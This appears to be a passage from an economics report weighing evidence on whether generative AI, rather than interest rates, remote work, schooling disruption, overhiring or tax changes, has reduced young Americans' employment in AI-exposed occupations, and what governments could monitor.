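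However, the measure is based on the effects of rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. It would rate a building firm as sensitive but could miss a software start-up that can no longer raise money. It also doesn't distinguish young workers from older ones. The result is good evidence against the usual effects of interest rates as an explanation, but not against an unusual effect on technology and professional services in 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet don't measure that effect directly either, since they infer it from workers' industries.

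*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the interest-rate explanation. It uses unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk that a worker in each occupational group was claiming benefits. This risk is usually lower in AI-exposed occupations, but the gap began to narrow in early 2022 and did not narrow faster after ChatGPT's release.

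Frank and colleagues then allowed the relationship between AI exposure and unemployment to vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. With that adjustment, they found no significant additional effect of exposure after ChatGPT came out. Without it, the same model produced a large and highly significant effect, so researchers who ignored interest rates could easily have blamed AI.

The records divide the workforce into only 22 groups and, like other claims data, miss many new graduates. Interest rates rose steeply only once in the period, so another lasting change that began in 2022 could fit the data about as well. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the trouble began before ChatGPT than that interest rates caused it.

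Researchers have used the same gap in timing in Sweden, where the central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. They found little evidence for the ChatGPT explanation in job advertisements from the public employment service, according to ProMarket.

Interest rates explain the early part of the American decline better than the later part. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the decline among exposed young workers becomes significant only in 2024 once they control for anything that affected a whole firm in a given month, so causes other than AI probably contributed to the earlier fall. The gap then continued to widen as rates stabilised and fell. Hiring can take time to recover from high rates, but interest rates alone don't easily explain why a recovery still hadn't begun by mid-2026.

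### Remote work

Remote work could make junior staff less attractive to employers because they need more supervision and learn by working alongside others. Suppose a junior earns $60,000 a year and produces work worth $80,000, but takes up 10% of the time of a senior colleague whose time is worth $150,000. The firm gains $5,000 a year. If remote work raises that share to 15%, the firm loses $2,500. It may still hire juniors to train them for senior jobs, but doing so is less worthwhile if they learn more slowly at home.

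*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tests this explanation against AI using 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with. The rank correlation between the two kinds of exposure across occupations is 0.77, where 1 would mean that both put occupations in the same order.

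When Lambert and Schindler looked at AI exposure alone, each additional standard deviation was associated with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. For remote work alone, the fall was 1.69 points. When they included both, the AI estimate shrank to 0.41 points, while the remote-work estimate was still 1.42. Comparisons within firms gave similar results.

They also found that firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted their hiring towards experienced people by about one percentage point more than similar firms that had not. If remote work is the cause, junior hiring should recover where firms bring people back to the office or get better at training them remotely, even if those firms use more AI.

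The ADP data support a much smaller role for remote work. Controlling for Lambert and Schindler's remote-work measure reduces the gap from 18 points to 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hiring.

The two teams define junior workers differently. Lambert and Schindler use Revelio's classification, which is based on job titles and work histories, while the payroll analysis uses age. A 35-year-old who changes career and takes an entry-level job is junior by Revelio's classification but not by age. Payroll records are more reliable for counting hires, but Lambert and Schindler's study covers four countries and far more firms, so neither result clearly overrides the other.

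Some of the effect that Lambert and Schindler attribute to remote work may come from AI. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) found that firms later adopted more generative AI if they had been under pressure to offer remote work during the pandemic because their competitors for staff offered it. A 10-percentage-point increase in a firm's remote hiring raised the share of its postings mentioning generative AI by 0.4 points. Lambert and Schindler matched firms on how exposed their occupations were to AI, but they had no comparable data on which firms used it.

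Remote work may also have made junior jobs easier to automate. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that remote work split junior jobs into separate tasks and made routine office work machine-readable. The same change could make the work easier to send abroad. Controlling for remote work may therefore also remove part of the effects of AI and offshoring.

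### Education and disrupted schooling

People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were between 15 and 19 when the pandemic closed schools in 2020. If they learned less as a result, employers might hire fewer of them for jobs that require a degree, and those jobs tend to be highly exposed to AI.

This explanation leads to two predictions that the AI explanation does not. The disadvantage should follow the same people as they get older, so that by 2030 it would appear among those aged 26 to 29. It should also affect graduate jobs in general, with little difference between those more and less exposed to AI.

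The ADP data partly fit the second prediction. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, young people's employment has fallen overall, and AI exposure makes much less difference than in the full sample. But in occupations where fewer than 30% have a degree, employment has grown in the least exposed jobs and fallen in the most exposed. Worse preparation for graduate jobs can't easily explain this difference, which extends to workers up to age 30.

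Controlling for the share of workers with a degree reduces the gap from 18 points to 9. Education may be a confounder if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling or a glut of graduates, hurt graduate jobs, which also tend to be more exposed to AI. If so, 9 points is the better estimate.

AI could also act through education, since degrees teach much of the codified knowledge that AI may replace most easily. If AI replaces junior accountants because it can do what they learned in their degrees, the loss will be greatest in occupations that employ many graduates. Comparing accountants only with people in other graduate jobs would then remove part of AI's effect, and 18 points would be closer to the truth.

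It is hard to tell from the data which of these interpretations is right. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there is no group of highly educated workers with very low exposure to compare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range, but AI's true contribution could be smaller than 9 points because other confounders may remain after controlling for education.

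Frank and colleagues found some evidence against the idea that AI harms graduates' job prospects by making their knowledge redundant. They compared the content of university courses with the tasks that AI can do, then followed graduates into their first jobs. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed tasks found work faster, though the effect was small. The course descriptions also dated from 2017 or earlier, and students who choose such courses may differ in other ways.

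Graduates from 2021 onwards were also less likely than earlier ones to enter jobs highly exposed to AI, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. They were under-represented in well-paid jobs too. This suggests a generally weak market for new graduates, at least in the early years.

### Overhiring and the trend before ChatGPT

Technology companies recruited heavily in 2021 and 2022, when demand for online services was high and borrowing was cheap. A company that has hired too many people will later stop recruiting, and may maintain its sales with fewer staff. This looks like AI substitution, but it should mainly occur at companies that overhired, and end once they no longer have surplus staff.

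The ADP gap does not depend on technology companies. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes it, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. Overhiring at other kinds of firm could still contribute to the gap, and we can look for it using the period before ChatGPT's release.

Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, was already changing well before November 2022. This relative employment rose about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 average to a peak in mid-2020, then fell about 30 points by June 2026. It was back to its 2018–2019 average by late 2022 and about 17 points below it by June 2026.

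The decline clearly began before the release of ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped at the old level, but the fall continued for more than three years. The argument is reasonable, but the rise to mid-2020 came before the boom in technology recruitment, so it was not overhiring in the usual sense. It happened when the pandemic had closed restaurants and shops while office staff worked from home. Much of the later reversal probably reflects the recovery of less exposed jobs.

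Overhiring can also push young people's employment below its normal level for a while. Suppose a software company usually recruits 100 graduates a year at age 22 and all of them stay, so it has 400 employees aged 22 to 25. It recruits 160 a year in 2021 and 2022, then only 70 a year for the next four years to bring its total headcount back to normal.

| End of year | Staff aged 22–25 | Difference from normal |
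|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 400 | None |
| 2022 | 520 | +30% |
| 2026 | 280 | −30% |

By 2026 the company has 30% fewer young staff than usual, although it needs as many people as before. The extra people it hired in 2021 and 2022 are now in their late twenties and hold jobs that younger people would otherwise have filled.

The ADP data don't fit this example well. In November 2022, young people's relative employment in exposed occupations was close to its 2018–2019 level, whereas the company in the example had 30% too many young staff. Firms may have overhired older workers instead, which would also leave less room for graduates later. But that effect should fade as those workers leave, and by June 2026 there was little sign that it had.

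### The tax treatment of software research

A change to Section 174 of the American tax code also took effect in 2022. Companies had been able to deduct the cost of research, including software developers' salaries, in the year they paid it. After the change, they had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years.

A company that spent all of its $10m in sales on American developers would have had no taxable profit under the old rule. Under the new one, it could deduct only $1m in the first year, because the deduction was spread over five years starting halfway through the first. It would owe tax on the other $9m, or about $1.9m at the 21% corporate rate, despite having made no money. It could claim the remaining deductions later, so the change mostly hurt companies that were short of cash.

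The tax change may have contributed to the fall in software hiring from 2022, but it can't explain a decline across so many other occupations. If it had been the main cause, hiring should have fallen for software developers and researchers but not for customer service staff or bookkeepers. The pressure should also have eased after a few years as the delayed deductions built up, and again after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025. But the ADP gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and it continued to widen into 2026. Frank and colleagues mention the tax change only as a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment.

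### Comparison with past recessions

If the recent pattern is unique to AI, it should not appear in earlier downturns. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) looks for it around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. It uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, official records of jobs by industry and age, and classifies industries by how exposed their present-day occupations are to AI.

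The measure is a triple difference. It is the change in young people's employment in exposed industries relative to other industries, minus the same figure for workers aged 35 to 44. This cancels out anything that changed young and older workers' total employment by the same percentage. It may not fully remove a shock to a single industry, because the two age groups can be spread differently across the exposed industries. The table converts the paper's results from logarithms to percentages.

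| Change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–2009 recession and aftermath | 2021–22 to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Triple difference | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The relative decline among young workers in exposed industries is about the same size in all three periods. Generative AI can't have caused the two earlier declines, so such a decline is not by itself a sign of AI. Young people in office-based industries seem to suffer more than others when employers there cut back, whatever the reason.

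Older workers' employment in exposed industries fell in both earlier periods but not in the recent one. This is weak evidence for a cause that affects only the young, as AI is thought to, because the recent increase among older workers is not statistically significant and employment in other industries was growing this time, whereas it mostly fell around the recessions. Compared with other industries, older workers' employment in exposed ones did slightly worse recently than in either earlier period.

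A gap this large also rarely opens without a recession. Meng and Chen calculated the same measure for 30 overlapping three-year periods outside the 2007–2009 recession. Nearly all the results were between −8% and +9%, well short of the recent figure. Something has therefore reduced young people's employment in exposed industries about as much as a recession would, while the wider economy has grown.

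Meng and Chen's data can't establish whether AI caused the gap they found for young workers. They tested for an effect of interest rates, but their measure was too weak to confirm it or rule it out. They also randomly reassigned exposure scores among industries to check whether the gap depends on AI exposure. A gap as large as the real one almost never appeared when they shuffled the scores across the whole economy, but one appeared about 12% of the time when they shuffled them only within broad sectors. The evidence that some sectors have done badly for young workers is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI exposure matters within a sector, and a shock to those sectors could have had many causes.

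## Whether firm data give earlier warning than national statistics

A firm-level indicator gives early warning if it appears before the official figures and they later show the same thing. The ADP payroll study is the best test so far. In August 2025, using data up to July, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations was falling relative to that of other young workers, and more than a year of official data has come out since. The ADP finding came first by several months. Official employer records now show a similar decline, but household surveys show a smaller one or none.

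### From August 2025 to the official figures

The Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), drawn from official employer records, show young people's jobs by industry. In a Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used them to look for the same decline. Meng and Chen compared the recent decline with past recessions, using both the QWI and the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also checked their results against the American Community Survey (ACS), a much larger household survey with yearly results.

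| Published | Data | Latest data | Relative change for young workers in exposed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | ADP payrolls | July 2025 | −13% |
| April 2026 | QWI (Tucker) | Mid-2025 | −12% |
| August 2026 | ACS (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 2024 | −2 points, not significant |
| November 2026 | QWI (Meng and Chen) | Late 2025 | −16% |
| November 2026 | CPS (Meng and Chen) | September 2026 | −12% |

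The studies define exposed work and the comparison group differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Tucker's data end at about the same time as the first ADP study's, but the paper appeared eight months later. That gap is a fair estimate of ADP's lead over the official employer records, though part of it is the time Tucker took to write the paper.

Official records might have given a warning before the ADP study did. Tucker finds that hiring of young workers in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The records are published after a delay of about a year, so the figures for early 2023 would have been available by mid-2024, a year before the ADP study. But a researcher would have had to know which age group and industries to compare. The ADP data therefore gave the earlier warning partly because researchers looked there first.

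ADP data are available little or no sooner than the CPS, which comes out within a month, but they cover a larger sample. Meng and Chen calculate that, for the period from November 2022 to June 2025, the CPS had an 80% chance of detecting a relative decline of about 11%, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. Warnings from the CPS can therefore come late, despite its quick publication, if researchers have to pool a year or more of answers to detect a change.

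### Why national totals barely move

Young workers made up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Employment of those young workers fell by about 11% from November 2022 to June 2026. As a share of all jobs, the fall was at most:

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

If the same were true of the whole country, about a million of its 160 million payroll jobs would have disappeared over 43 months, or roughly 23,000 a month. This estimate is probably too high, because ADP's sample over-represents exposed occupations. Even a loss of 23,000 jobs a month would be well within the monthly payroll survey's margin of error, which is more than 100,000 jobs either way.

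More accurate counts would not make the loss visible in national payrolls. Payrolls grew by 3.1% over the period and would have grown by about 3.7% without a loss of this size, but nobody could have predicted employment growth closely enough to notice the difference. Growth in other jobs also hides the loss, which is why young people's total employment in the ADP sample fell by only about 2%.

The unemployment rate can also miss a fall in hiring among people entering the workforce. Atkinson and Yamco, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found lower employment in AI-exposed occupations only among younger workers. The main cause was that fewer people moved straight from outside the workforce into these jobs, rather than layoffs or longer searches by unemployed people. Graduates who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed. Those who are looking but have never had a job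 have no previous occupation, so researchers can't classify them as coming from exposed or unexposed work.

### What the official employer records confirm

Tucker's study is the strongest confirmation of the ADP finding, because the QWI cover most private employers, not just those that use ADP. Tucker compared narrowly defined industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12.4% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. As in the ADP data, the main cause was lower hiring, and the pattern appeared in most sectors.

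The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because exposed industries employed fewer young people by then. A recovery in the rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that hiring has recovered. For example, if an industry employs 100 young people and hires 40 a year, its hiring rate is 40%. If hiring falls to 34 and young employment falls to 85, the rate is 40% again (34 ÷ 85), although the industry is still hiring 15% fewer young people.

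Because the QWI don't record occupation, Tucker's results don't show whether the losses were in jobs that AI can help with. Tucker also finds some evidence that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, and estimates that interest-rate changes could explain up to a quarter of the fall in employment, or about three percentage points. The official records therefore support the ADP data more clearly on the direction of the change than on its cause.

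The decline continued in later QWI data. On the measure that Meng and Chen used for past recessions, young people's relative employment in exposed industries averaged 7% below its 2021–22 level from the start of 2023 to mid-2025, and 14% below it in the second half of 2025. ADP's gap also widened over this period.

### Where ADP and the American Community Survey disagree

The American Community Survey (ACS) gives the best reason to doubt the size of ADP's estimate. At ADP's firms, employment of young workers between 2022 and 2024 grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the ACS, it grew 2 points less, with a margin of error from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. Limiting the ACS to full-time civilian employees, the kind of workers in the ADP sample, made almost no difference.

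Brynjolfsson and colleagues then compared the two sources by sector. The figures below are the growth of the most exposed fifth minus that of the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

| Sector | ADP | ACS | ACS margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −13 | −2 | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 | −21 | −35 to −7 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 | +25 | +10 to +39 |

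The ADP and ACS data agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where exposed office work is common. The ACS estimate for that sector has a wide margin of error, but the range excludes zero. The two sources disagree mostly in education, health and public administration, where the ACS shows exposed jobs growing much faster than others. ADP's clients may not be typical employers in that sector, much of which is public.

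Some of the disagreement may come from a change in the ACS. Each respondent represents a number of people, and the Census Bureau revised those numbers for 2024 after improving its immigration estimates. If 100 employed respondents each represented 100 people one year and 110 the next, employment would appear to rise by 10% even if nobody was hired. The Census Bureau therefore advises users to compare percentages and averages where possible, but the ADP comparison needs totals.

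Counting respondents without weights increases the ACS gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points. In education, health and public administration, it reduces the difference between exposed and less exposed jobs by 13 points. But unweighted counts also change when some groups become less willing to answer the survey, and even the 4.7-point gap is only about a third of ADP's.

### Did ADP see it first, or are its firms unusual?

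If the ADP data showed a national decline early, other data should later show a decline of similar size. If the firms in the ADP data are unusual, the national decline should remain smaller. The CPS data offer some support for each explanation.

From April 2024 to June 2025, young people's relative employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations was about 1% below its 2022 level in the CPS, with a margin of error from 9% below to 7% above. That range excludes the 13-point gap in the ADP data for 2024. The comparison slightly overstates the difference between the two sources, because Meng and Chen's comparison group includes the second most exposed fifth of occupations, where young workers in the ADP data had also lost ground.

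From July 2025 to September 2026, the CPS estimate fell to −12%, with a margin of error from −21% to −2%. This looks like the household survey catching up with ADP a year later. But the −12% combines four changes:

- Employment of 22 to 25-year-olds hardly changed in exposed occupations (+0.2%).
- It grew by about 8% in other occupations.
- Among people aged 30 to 49, employment grew by about 9% in exposed occupations.
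- It grew by about 4% in other occupations for the same age group.

The CPS shows no fall in the number of young people in exposed jobs, whereas ADP shows a fall of 11%. About two fifths of the CPS gap comes from older workers doing better in exposed occupations than in others. The sudden move in the CPS from −1% to −12% is also hard to reconcile with ADP's gradual decline, which suggests that much of the change could be noise.

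The result also depends on how the data are averaged. When Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the CPS gap shrank to 2% and was not statistically significant. That method counts a small occupation in Wyoming as much as software development in California, so it describes the typical occupation better than the typical worker. The QWI decline remained large under a similar calculation.

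The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations. ADP's data showed the change early and probably in the right direction, at least in professional, information and financial services. They probably overstate its size for the country as a whole. Some of the young people who lost jobs or were not hired at firms in the sample may have found work at firms outside it.

An early figure can also change after publication. The original 13% figure for the most exposed fifth of occupations changed when the team improved its data. A government that had acted on the original figure would have been right that young workers were losing ground but had a poor estimate of how many jobs were at stake.

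### The null results from the household survey

Several teams, including the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, found no clear effect of AI in the Current Population Survey. The lab's October 2025 report, covered in Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025), found no discernible disruption to the broader labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's executive director told Fortune (2026) in February that there still seemed to be no major effects on the wider economy. Its May 2026 report again found no clear relative decline in employment.

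One of the Budget Lab's main measures is the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. A large movement of workers out of office jobs would show up in this measure, but the change in the ADP data is too small to stand out. Even if every job in the 0.6% calculation moved to another occupation, the mix would change by only about 0.6 percentage points over three and a half years, so the Budget Lab and ADP results are compatible.

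Bharat Chandar found little effect in the CPS a few months before he and his co-authors found one in ADP's records. In an interview in Thompson's *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, he said the main advantage of the ADP data was the precision gained by following millions of workers every month. Lower precision in the CPS is a good explanation for a null result among young workers in particular occupations, but not for the ACS gap, which is small and fairly precisely estimated.

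Eckhardt and Goldschlag, at the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found slightly higher unemployment among exposed workers in 2025 by some measures of exposure, but they did not consider this evidence of an effect of AI. Massenkoff and McCrory, the Anthropic researchers, also found only a small, statistically insignificant difference in unemployment in March 2026. However, Digital Applied (2026) reports that they found a 14% fall in the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations. This fall was only marginally significant, but it points to the same group and the same cause as the ADP data.

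The most recent null result comes from *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), which uses CPS data for June, July and August 2026, months when many new graduates are looking for work. Fairlie and Wu expected that 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to appear. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

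Unemployment is a poor guide to the quality of graduates' jobs, though. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau working paper, found that among graduates from the most AI-exposed majors, employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. An accounting graduate who takes a job in a shop would lower average earnings without raising unemployment.

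The monthly figures are too volatile to settle the question. In June 2026, Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said that unemployment seemed to be rising faster in the occupations least exposed to AI. HRD America's *The hidden AI jobs effect in the latest labor statistics* reported that by August unemployment was rising in the broad group that includes software developers, but noted that this might be noise in a single month's data.

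### What the null results rule out

A null result is informative only if the data could have detected a substantial effect. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) tests whether the Current Population Survey (CPS) could rule out "full conversion", the extreme case in which firms turn all the working time that AI saves into job cuts. For example, if AI saves each of 20 accountants two hours in a 40-hour week, the firm saves 40 hours and cuts one job.

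The calculation starts with surveys in which American workers reported how much they used generative AI and how much time it saved them. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, they spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using it and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Over the period Meng and Chen used for their main test, each hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours. If firms turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by roughly 0.36% for every 1% of working time spent using AI.

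Next, Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison of more and less exposed occupations from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in the more exposed occupations grew by about 1% more than in the others, but the margin of error ran from roughly 5% less to 8% more. Their figures imply that the more exposed group spent about 13 percentage points more of its working time with AI. The approximate test is then:

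- Largest response the data allow: 5.0 ÷ 12.8 ≈ 0.39
- Response with full conversion: 0.36
- Fall in relative employment with full conversion: 0.36 × 12.8 ≈ 4.6%

A fall of 4.6% lies just inside the margin of error, so the null result doesn't rule out full conversion. A similar test based on Chandar's comparison gives an upper limit of 0.45, which is above the 0.35 for full conversion.

The central estimate shows no job loss, and the data are about equally compatible with a gain of several percent, so the result does not make full conversion likely. But the data do not rule out a large effect. Full conversion of 2.2% of working hours would mean about 3.5 million fewer jobs in a workforce of 160 million. The ADP pattern would mean about a million fewer jobs even if it applied to the whole country, so it does not conflict with these null results.

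0.39 and 0.36 are close enough for technical choices to matter. In one version that removed the trend from 2015 to 2019, an earlier calculation with 499 random resamples excluded full conversion. When Meng and Chen used nearly two million resamples, the upper limit moved to 0.38 and the result no longer excluded full conversion. They also chose several parts of the method after seeing the results.

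The test's main assumption is that the time people spend using AI at work rises in proportion to their occupation's exposure score. Across 22 broad occupational groups, AI use rose only about a quarter as steeply as this assumption implies. If the same held for detailed occupations, AI use would differ much less between exposed and less exposed workers than the test assumes, and the null results would rule out even less. Better data on how many hours people in each occupation use AI would help as much as a larger employment survey.

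### Goldman Sachs's changing estimates

Goldman Sachs at first found no overall effect of AI on jobs but now says that official data show one. In December 2025 its economists found no relationship between AI exposure and job outcomes across the economy, according to Fortune (2025). But they found that companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply that year. As in the ADP study, a sign appeared in company data before the economists could see an effect in national data.

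By April 2026, Goldman estimated that AI was costing the United States 16,000 jobs a month. BeInCrypto's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Cost US Economy 16,000 Jobs Per Month* notes that this left out hiring to build data centres. According to Rework, the bank put the net loss at 11,000 a month in June, when data-centre construction was adding about 9,000 jobs a month. If the June figure subtracts all of those construction jobs, the loss elsewhere had risen to about 20,000 a month. Applying the ADP pattern to the whole country gives a similar figure of 23,000, though the two estimates use different methods and assumptions. Goldman thought AI had raised the unemployment rate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

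In August 2026, Goldman's economists wrote that AI's effects on hiring were "clearly visible in official and unofficial employment data" but limited to a few industries and groups of workers. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a more recent note that describes AI's impact as "increasingly visible in recent months". A Goldman memo from late October had reported effects outside technology, in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

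In the August figures, employment in American call centres was 39% below its historical trend. The shortfall was 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany, according to Kelly Education. Comparing countries helps to rule out purely American causes, such as the tax treatment of software research. But firms have been moving call centres abroad for decades, and the size of any shortfall depends on the years used to calculate the trend. Goldman found that, across occupations in the United States, Canada and France, 10% exposure to AI was associated with only 0.1 percentage points less employment growth a year.

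In October, Goldman used the Displaced Worker Supplement, a government survey of job loss conducted every two years. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that people who had lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025 took roughly a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new one. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. These workers are counted as "AI-displaced" because they lost jobs in exposed occupations, whether or not AI took over their work. The survey also leaves out people who never got a first job, the group for whom ADP's data gave the earliest warning.

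Goldman changed its view about a year after the first ADP study. This only partly supports the case that private data gave early warning, because Goldman's August assessment also drew on unofficial data.

### False alarms

Even an indicator that usually detects substitution can be wrong about most of the firms it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 firms are replacing workers with AI. An indicator, such as a sharp fall in job postings while sales hold up, flags 80% of those firms and 15% of the rest:

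- It correctly flags 50 × 0.80 = 40 firms and misses 10.
- It wrongly flags 950 × 0.15 ≈ 143 firms.
- The share of flags that are right is 40 ÷ 183 ≈ 22%.

Only 22% of flagged firms are replacing workers with AI. The indicator is still useful, because that is more than four times the 5% rate among all firms. But a newspaper that counted every flagged firm as replacing workers with AI would report 183 such firms when the true number was 50.

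The share of correct flags depends on how common substitution is and how often the indicator flags firms that are not replacing workers with AI. The detection rate is 80% throughout the table.

| Situation | Firms replacing workers | Share of other firms flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 15% | 40 | 143 | 22% |
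| More selective indicator | 50 | 5% | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| Economic downturn | 50 | 40% | 40 | 380 | 10% |
| Widespread substitution | 200 | 15% | 160 | 120 | 57% |

The same indicator becomes more reliable as substitution spreads, so it is least reliable early on, when a warning would be most valuable. In a downturn, the number of flagged firms more than doubles even though no more firms have replaced workers with AI.

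Counting only the firms that a second indicator also flags can help. If the second indicator has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, 32 of the 40 correct flags remain but only about 21 of the 143 false ones, so 60% of the remaining flags are right. However, this approach misses 18 of the 50 firms. Errors in firm-level indicators also often overlap, because a firm that outsources its customer service will both post fewer jobs and report higher revenue per employee. If the second indicator repeated half of the first one's false flags, only about 31% of the remaining flags would be right.

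The error rates in these examples are invented. Real rates can't be measured because researchers have no reliable list of firms that have replaced workers with AI. Public announcements are a poor substitute, since some firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others use AI to avoid hiring without announcing it.

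## What a government could monitor

To start building the missing list of firms that have replaced workers with AI, a government could require employers to declare AI-related job cuts. It could also add detail to records it already collects, obtain data from private companies, or link an existing survey to employment records.

### New York's layoff notices

New York requires larger employers to notify the state at least 90 days before a mass layoff. Since March 2025, the notice form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff. An employer that ticks the box must say whether the technology was AI or something else, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*. National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation.

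If AI had contributed to layoffs at 5% of those companies, and all of them had answered truthfully, the chance that none would tick the box would be less than one in 3,000 (0.95 multiplied by itself 160 times). Either AI played a part in very few of these layoffs or companies didn't report it. Under-reporting seems likely, since American employers have publicly blamed AI for more than 140,000 job cuts this year. A company that mentions AI to investors may see its share price rise, but it gains nothing by ticking the box and may attract bad publicity. Leaving the box empty carries little risk because the state would struggle to disprove a company's account of its motives.

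The notices arrive three months before anyone loses a job, and the extra question takes a minute to answer and reveals nothing about individual workers. But the notices cover only layoffs, so a hiring freeze doesn't produce one. Beech adds that layoff notices leave out remote workers and smaller employers, and that states don't share them with the federal government.

Several proposals would extend the idea. The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would add AI disclosure to the state's layoff-notice law. In California, an executive order directed the state's employment department to recommend changes to the state's layoff notices, according to CAPPS's *New Developments for California Employers*. A federal bill described in PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would require employers to say when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff and to estimate the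 percentage of jobs lost to it.

All of these would still rely on employers to state the cause of a layoff. It would be better to ask how many people the firm employs in each occupation before and after the layoff, and whether a contractor or a foreign office will take over the work, because an official can check the answers. They would help rule out outsourcing and offshoring, though they would not prove that AI was responsible.

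### The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (S. 3108), a 2025 bill before the U.S. Congress, would require quarterly reports whether or not a firm was planning a mass layoff. Public companies and federal agencies would report how many people they had laid off, hired or were retraining because of AI, and how many posts they had left unfilled because of it. The Labor Department would have 180 days to decide which private firms must also report, according to PolicyRisk, and could let firms comply by answering revised official surveys.

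Employers would report within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and the department would report to Congress within 60 days. A layoff in early January would therefore appear in a report at the end of May, almost five months later, while one in late March would appear in the same report after two months. These reports would be slower than the monthly surveys but faster than the official records of jobs by age and industry.

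The count of unfilled posts is the bill's most useful feature, because no official source records this kind of displacement. It is also the easiest to manipulate. A translation agency that would have created 25 posts without AI can say it never planned to create them, and there would be no record to disprove it. A company could also easily exaggerate retraining by counting everyone who took a one-hour course on using a chatbot.

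The bill counts layoffs and hires "substantially due to" AI, as PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* summarises it. Suppose a company has 500 support staff. Falling sales cut its customers' queries by 10%, and AI then handles 20% of the queries that remain. The company needs 500 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 360 people, so it lays off 140. It could defend any of four answers:

- 140, because AI was a substantial factor in the decision as a whole.
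- 100, because AI alone would have reduced the staff from 500 to 400.
- 90, because the fall in sales would have left 450 staff and AI removed the rest.
- 0, because managers would not have cut anyone if sales had held up.

A national total would add up answers from companies that used different rules. The government could set one rule for all of them, but each company would still have to estimate what would have happened without AI.

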